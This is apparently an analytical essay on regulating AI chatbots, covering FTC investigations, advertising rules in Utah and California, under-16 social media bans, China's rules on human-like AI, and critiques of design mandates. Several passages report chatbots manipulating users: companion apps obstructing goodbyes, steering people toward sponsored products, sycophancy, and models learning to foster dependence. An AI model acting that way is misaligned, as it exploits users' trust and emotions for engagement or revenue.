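The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer protection agency, can act against chatbot companies under existing law if their practices are unfair or deceptive. A practice is deceptive if it misleads reasonable consumers about something that matters to them. It is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh.

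In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character Technologies, to explain how they test companion chatbots for harm to children and how they make money from engagement. The inquiry was a study, and the FTC did not accuse anyone of breaking the law. In October 2026 the agency confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible consumer protection violations, CBS News reported. It reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios later reported that it had also demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. The subpoenas are part of an investigation and are not findings of wrongdoing, but they could give the agency the kind of internal records that outsiders have lacked.

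Senator Edward Markey wrote to OpenAI and other AI companies in January 2026, after OpenAI announced its advertising plans, to ask how they would protect users from deceptive ads in chatbots.

No federal law specifically covers such advertisements, but two states have narrow rules. Utah's law, in force since May 2025, covers chatbots that offer something like therapy. Their operators must label advertisements and may not choose or tailor them based on what a person tells the chatbot. ChatGPT probably falls outside this law because OpenAI does not present it as a therapist.

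From July 2027, California's SB 1119 will cover companion chatbots used by minors. Operators will have to label advertisements and may not target them using personal information from a child's conversations, though they may respond to an interest in a product that the child expresses in the current session. For example, a chatbot could show an advertisement for running shoes to a teenager who asks about them, but could not advertise a diet to a teenager because they said they hate their body.

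The law's list of behaviour to prevent includes advertising in a conversation that breaks these rules, but exempts recommendations that the user explicitly requests. This exemption could matter because the chatbot in the e-book experiments steered participants after they had asked for recommendations. The separate duty to label advertisements might still apply to a paid recommendation.

Only general consumer law protects adults who see advertisements in ChatGPT. OpenAI has promised in its published principles that advertisers will not influence answers, and if it broke that promise, the FTC could treat this as deception. The FTC would find it harder to pursue a company that had made no such promise, so the current law may discourage companies from making clear commitments.

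### Age bans

Since 10 December 2025, platforms in Australia have had to take "reasonable steps" to keep people under 16 from having accounts. Companies face penalties under the law, but children and parents do not. The Australian government says platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts by mid-January 2026.

That figure overstated the ban's effect. Smalley reports that researchers working for the government later found that 61% of children aged 12 to 15 could still get into accounts on major platforms. Some of the removed accounts may have been duplicates or unused, and a child who loses one account can open another with a false age. In September, Parliament doubled the maximum fine to A$99 million (about US$68 million) and gave the regulator stronger powers to investigate.

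The 61% figure does not show how much the ban achieved unless we also know how many children had accounts before it. The ban has cut access by about a third if 90% had accounts, but by only about an eighth if 70% did.

Incomplete compliance also makes any benefit harder to detect. Suppose access fell from 90% to 61%, and leaving social media improves a child's mental health by 0.06 standard deviations, as leaving Facebook did for adults. The average across all children would improve by less than 0.02 standard deviations, too little for most surveys to detect. The main argument for a ban is that children benefit more when their friends leave too, but a child who leaves because of the Australian law may still find most classmates online. A disappointing result would therefore not show that a well-enforced ban would fail. Australia's online safety regulator is following more than 4,000 children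 and their families for at least two years, which should provide better evidence on well-being than counts of accounts.

The British government plans a similar ban for under-16s. According to a Chinese news report, *欧盟围堵算法成瘾* (张, 2026), Parliament could approve it by the end of 2026 at the earliest, and it would take effect in spring 2027. The government's qualitative pilot offers little evidence on whether a ban will improve mental health.

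France's parliament passed a ban for under-15s in July 2026, but the Constitutional Council blocked it. 张 reports that the council found problems with freedom of expression, privacy and the law's method of verifying ages, so the government must revise it. American companies and civil liberties groups raise much the same objections, and the French decision shows that these can succeed even where the First Amendment doesn't apply.

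If countries introduce bans at different times, researchers can compare them much as they compared the colleges that got Facebook at different times. The results would be less reliable, because there are far fewer countries than colleges and each will enforce its ban differently.

### China's rules on human-like AI

China's rules address emotional manipulation by chatbots more directly than any American law does for adults. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, published draft measures on "human-like interactive" AI in December 2025. The final version took effect on 15 July 2026.

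The measures cover services that imitate human personality and interact with users emotionally. The draft barred companies from making it a design goal to replace users' social contacts, control their psychology or induce addiction. It also told them to do the following:

- watch for signs of extreme emotion or dependence, and intervene when they appear
- remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use
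- let users leave easily, without the service obstructing them
- have a person take over the conversation when a user explicitly mentions suicide or self-harm

The ban on obstructing an exit would cover replies to goodbyes like those De Freitas and colleagues found in companion apps. The ban on certain design goals is weaker than it sounds, because a chatbot trained on user ratings can learn to encourage dependence without anyone at the company intending it.

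Detecting dependence also requires close monitoring of intimate conversations. In a country where the state censors online speech and can demand companies' data, people may have good reason to fear how a record of their emotional state will be used. Democracies face a milder version of this trade-off between safety and privacy, since California's crisis rules also depend on software that scans what children write.

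### Objections to design duties

Ambrose accepts that recent suicides show that chatbots need effective rules, but argues that legislators are reusing a flawed approach from social media regulation. Ambrose recommends parental controls, digital literacy, disclosure of paid content and protocols for conversations about suicide, and opposes universal age checks, time limits, bans on targeted advertising and what the report calls scapegoating sycophancy.

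The objection to age checks is strong when a law requires every adult to prove their age, as the GUARD Act would. NetChoice warned that SB 976 would force companies to collect sensitive data from both adults and minors. SB 1119 mostly avoids this problem by letting chatbot companies either rely on an age bracket supplied by the user's device or app store, or give everyone the main protections designed for children. The first option resembles ITIF's own proposal for a "child flag" that parents set once on a device. It protects privacy, but a child can evade the rules by using a device set up for an adult.

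Time limits suit feeds better than chatbots. Two hours of short videos are mostly entertainment, whereas a teenager might spend two hours with a chatbot preparing for an exam. SB 1119's limit covers all the companion chatbots that one company operates, and its definition of a companion chatbot may be broad enough to include ChatGPT. Parents can raise the limit, but some won't use the settings, and their children may also have the fewest alternatives for help with schoolwork. A limit on only emotional conversations would avoid this problem, but the company would have to classify everything a child says.

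The evidence is less favourable to ITIF's position on sycophancy and advertising. People tend to prefer a flattering chatbot, so customers' choices will not necessarily reduce sycophancy. ITIF wants companies to disclose paid content but opposes banning targeted advertising. When a chatbot warned e-book readers about its sponsored recommendations, more than half still chose a sponsored book, so disclosure alone looks inadequate.

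A patchwork of state laws would also be expensive to follow, as Ambrose warns, especially for small companies. But states are acting partly because Congress has not, and if researchers can get the data, they could compare the effects of different state laws to see which rules work.

Supporters of early regulation draw the opposite lesson from social media. Belli, who co-founded Twitter's team on machine learning ethics, argues in *AI Chatbots Need the Guardrails Social Media Never Got* (2026) that governments waited too long to regulate and left companies to test themselves. Outsiders can study a public feed by collecting what it shows, but only the user and the company can see a chatbot's conversations. Belli therefore wants independent audits, and asks what advertisements a chatbot will show someone who has just told it a secret they have told no one else.

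SB 1119 requires independent audits, the first by 2029 and then every two years. The public will see only a high-level summary, but the attorney general can obtain the full report. Companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt until 2032. This exemption probably covers some of the companion apps that gave the most manipulative replies when users said goodbye. ChatGPT would face audits before those apps, although it has already had far more outside scrutiny.
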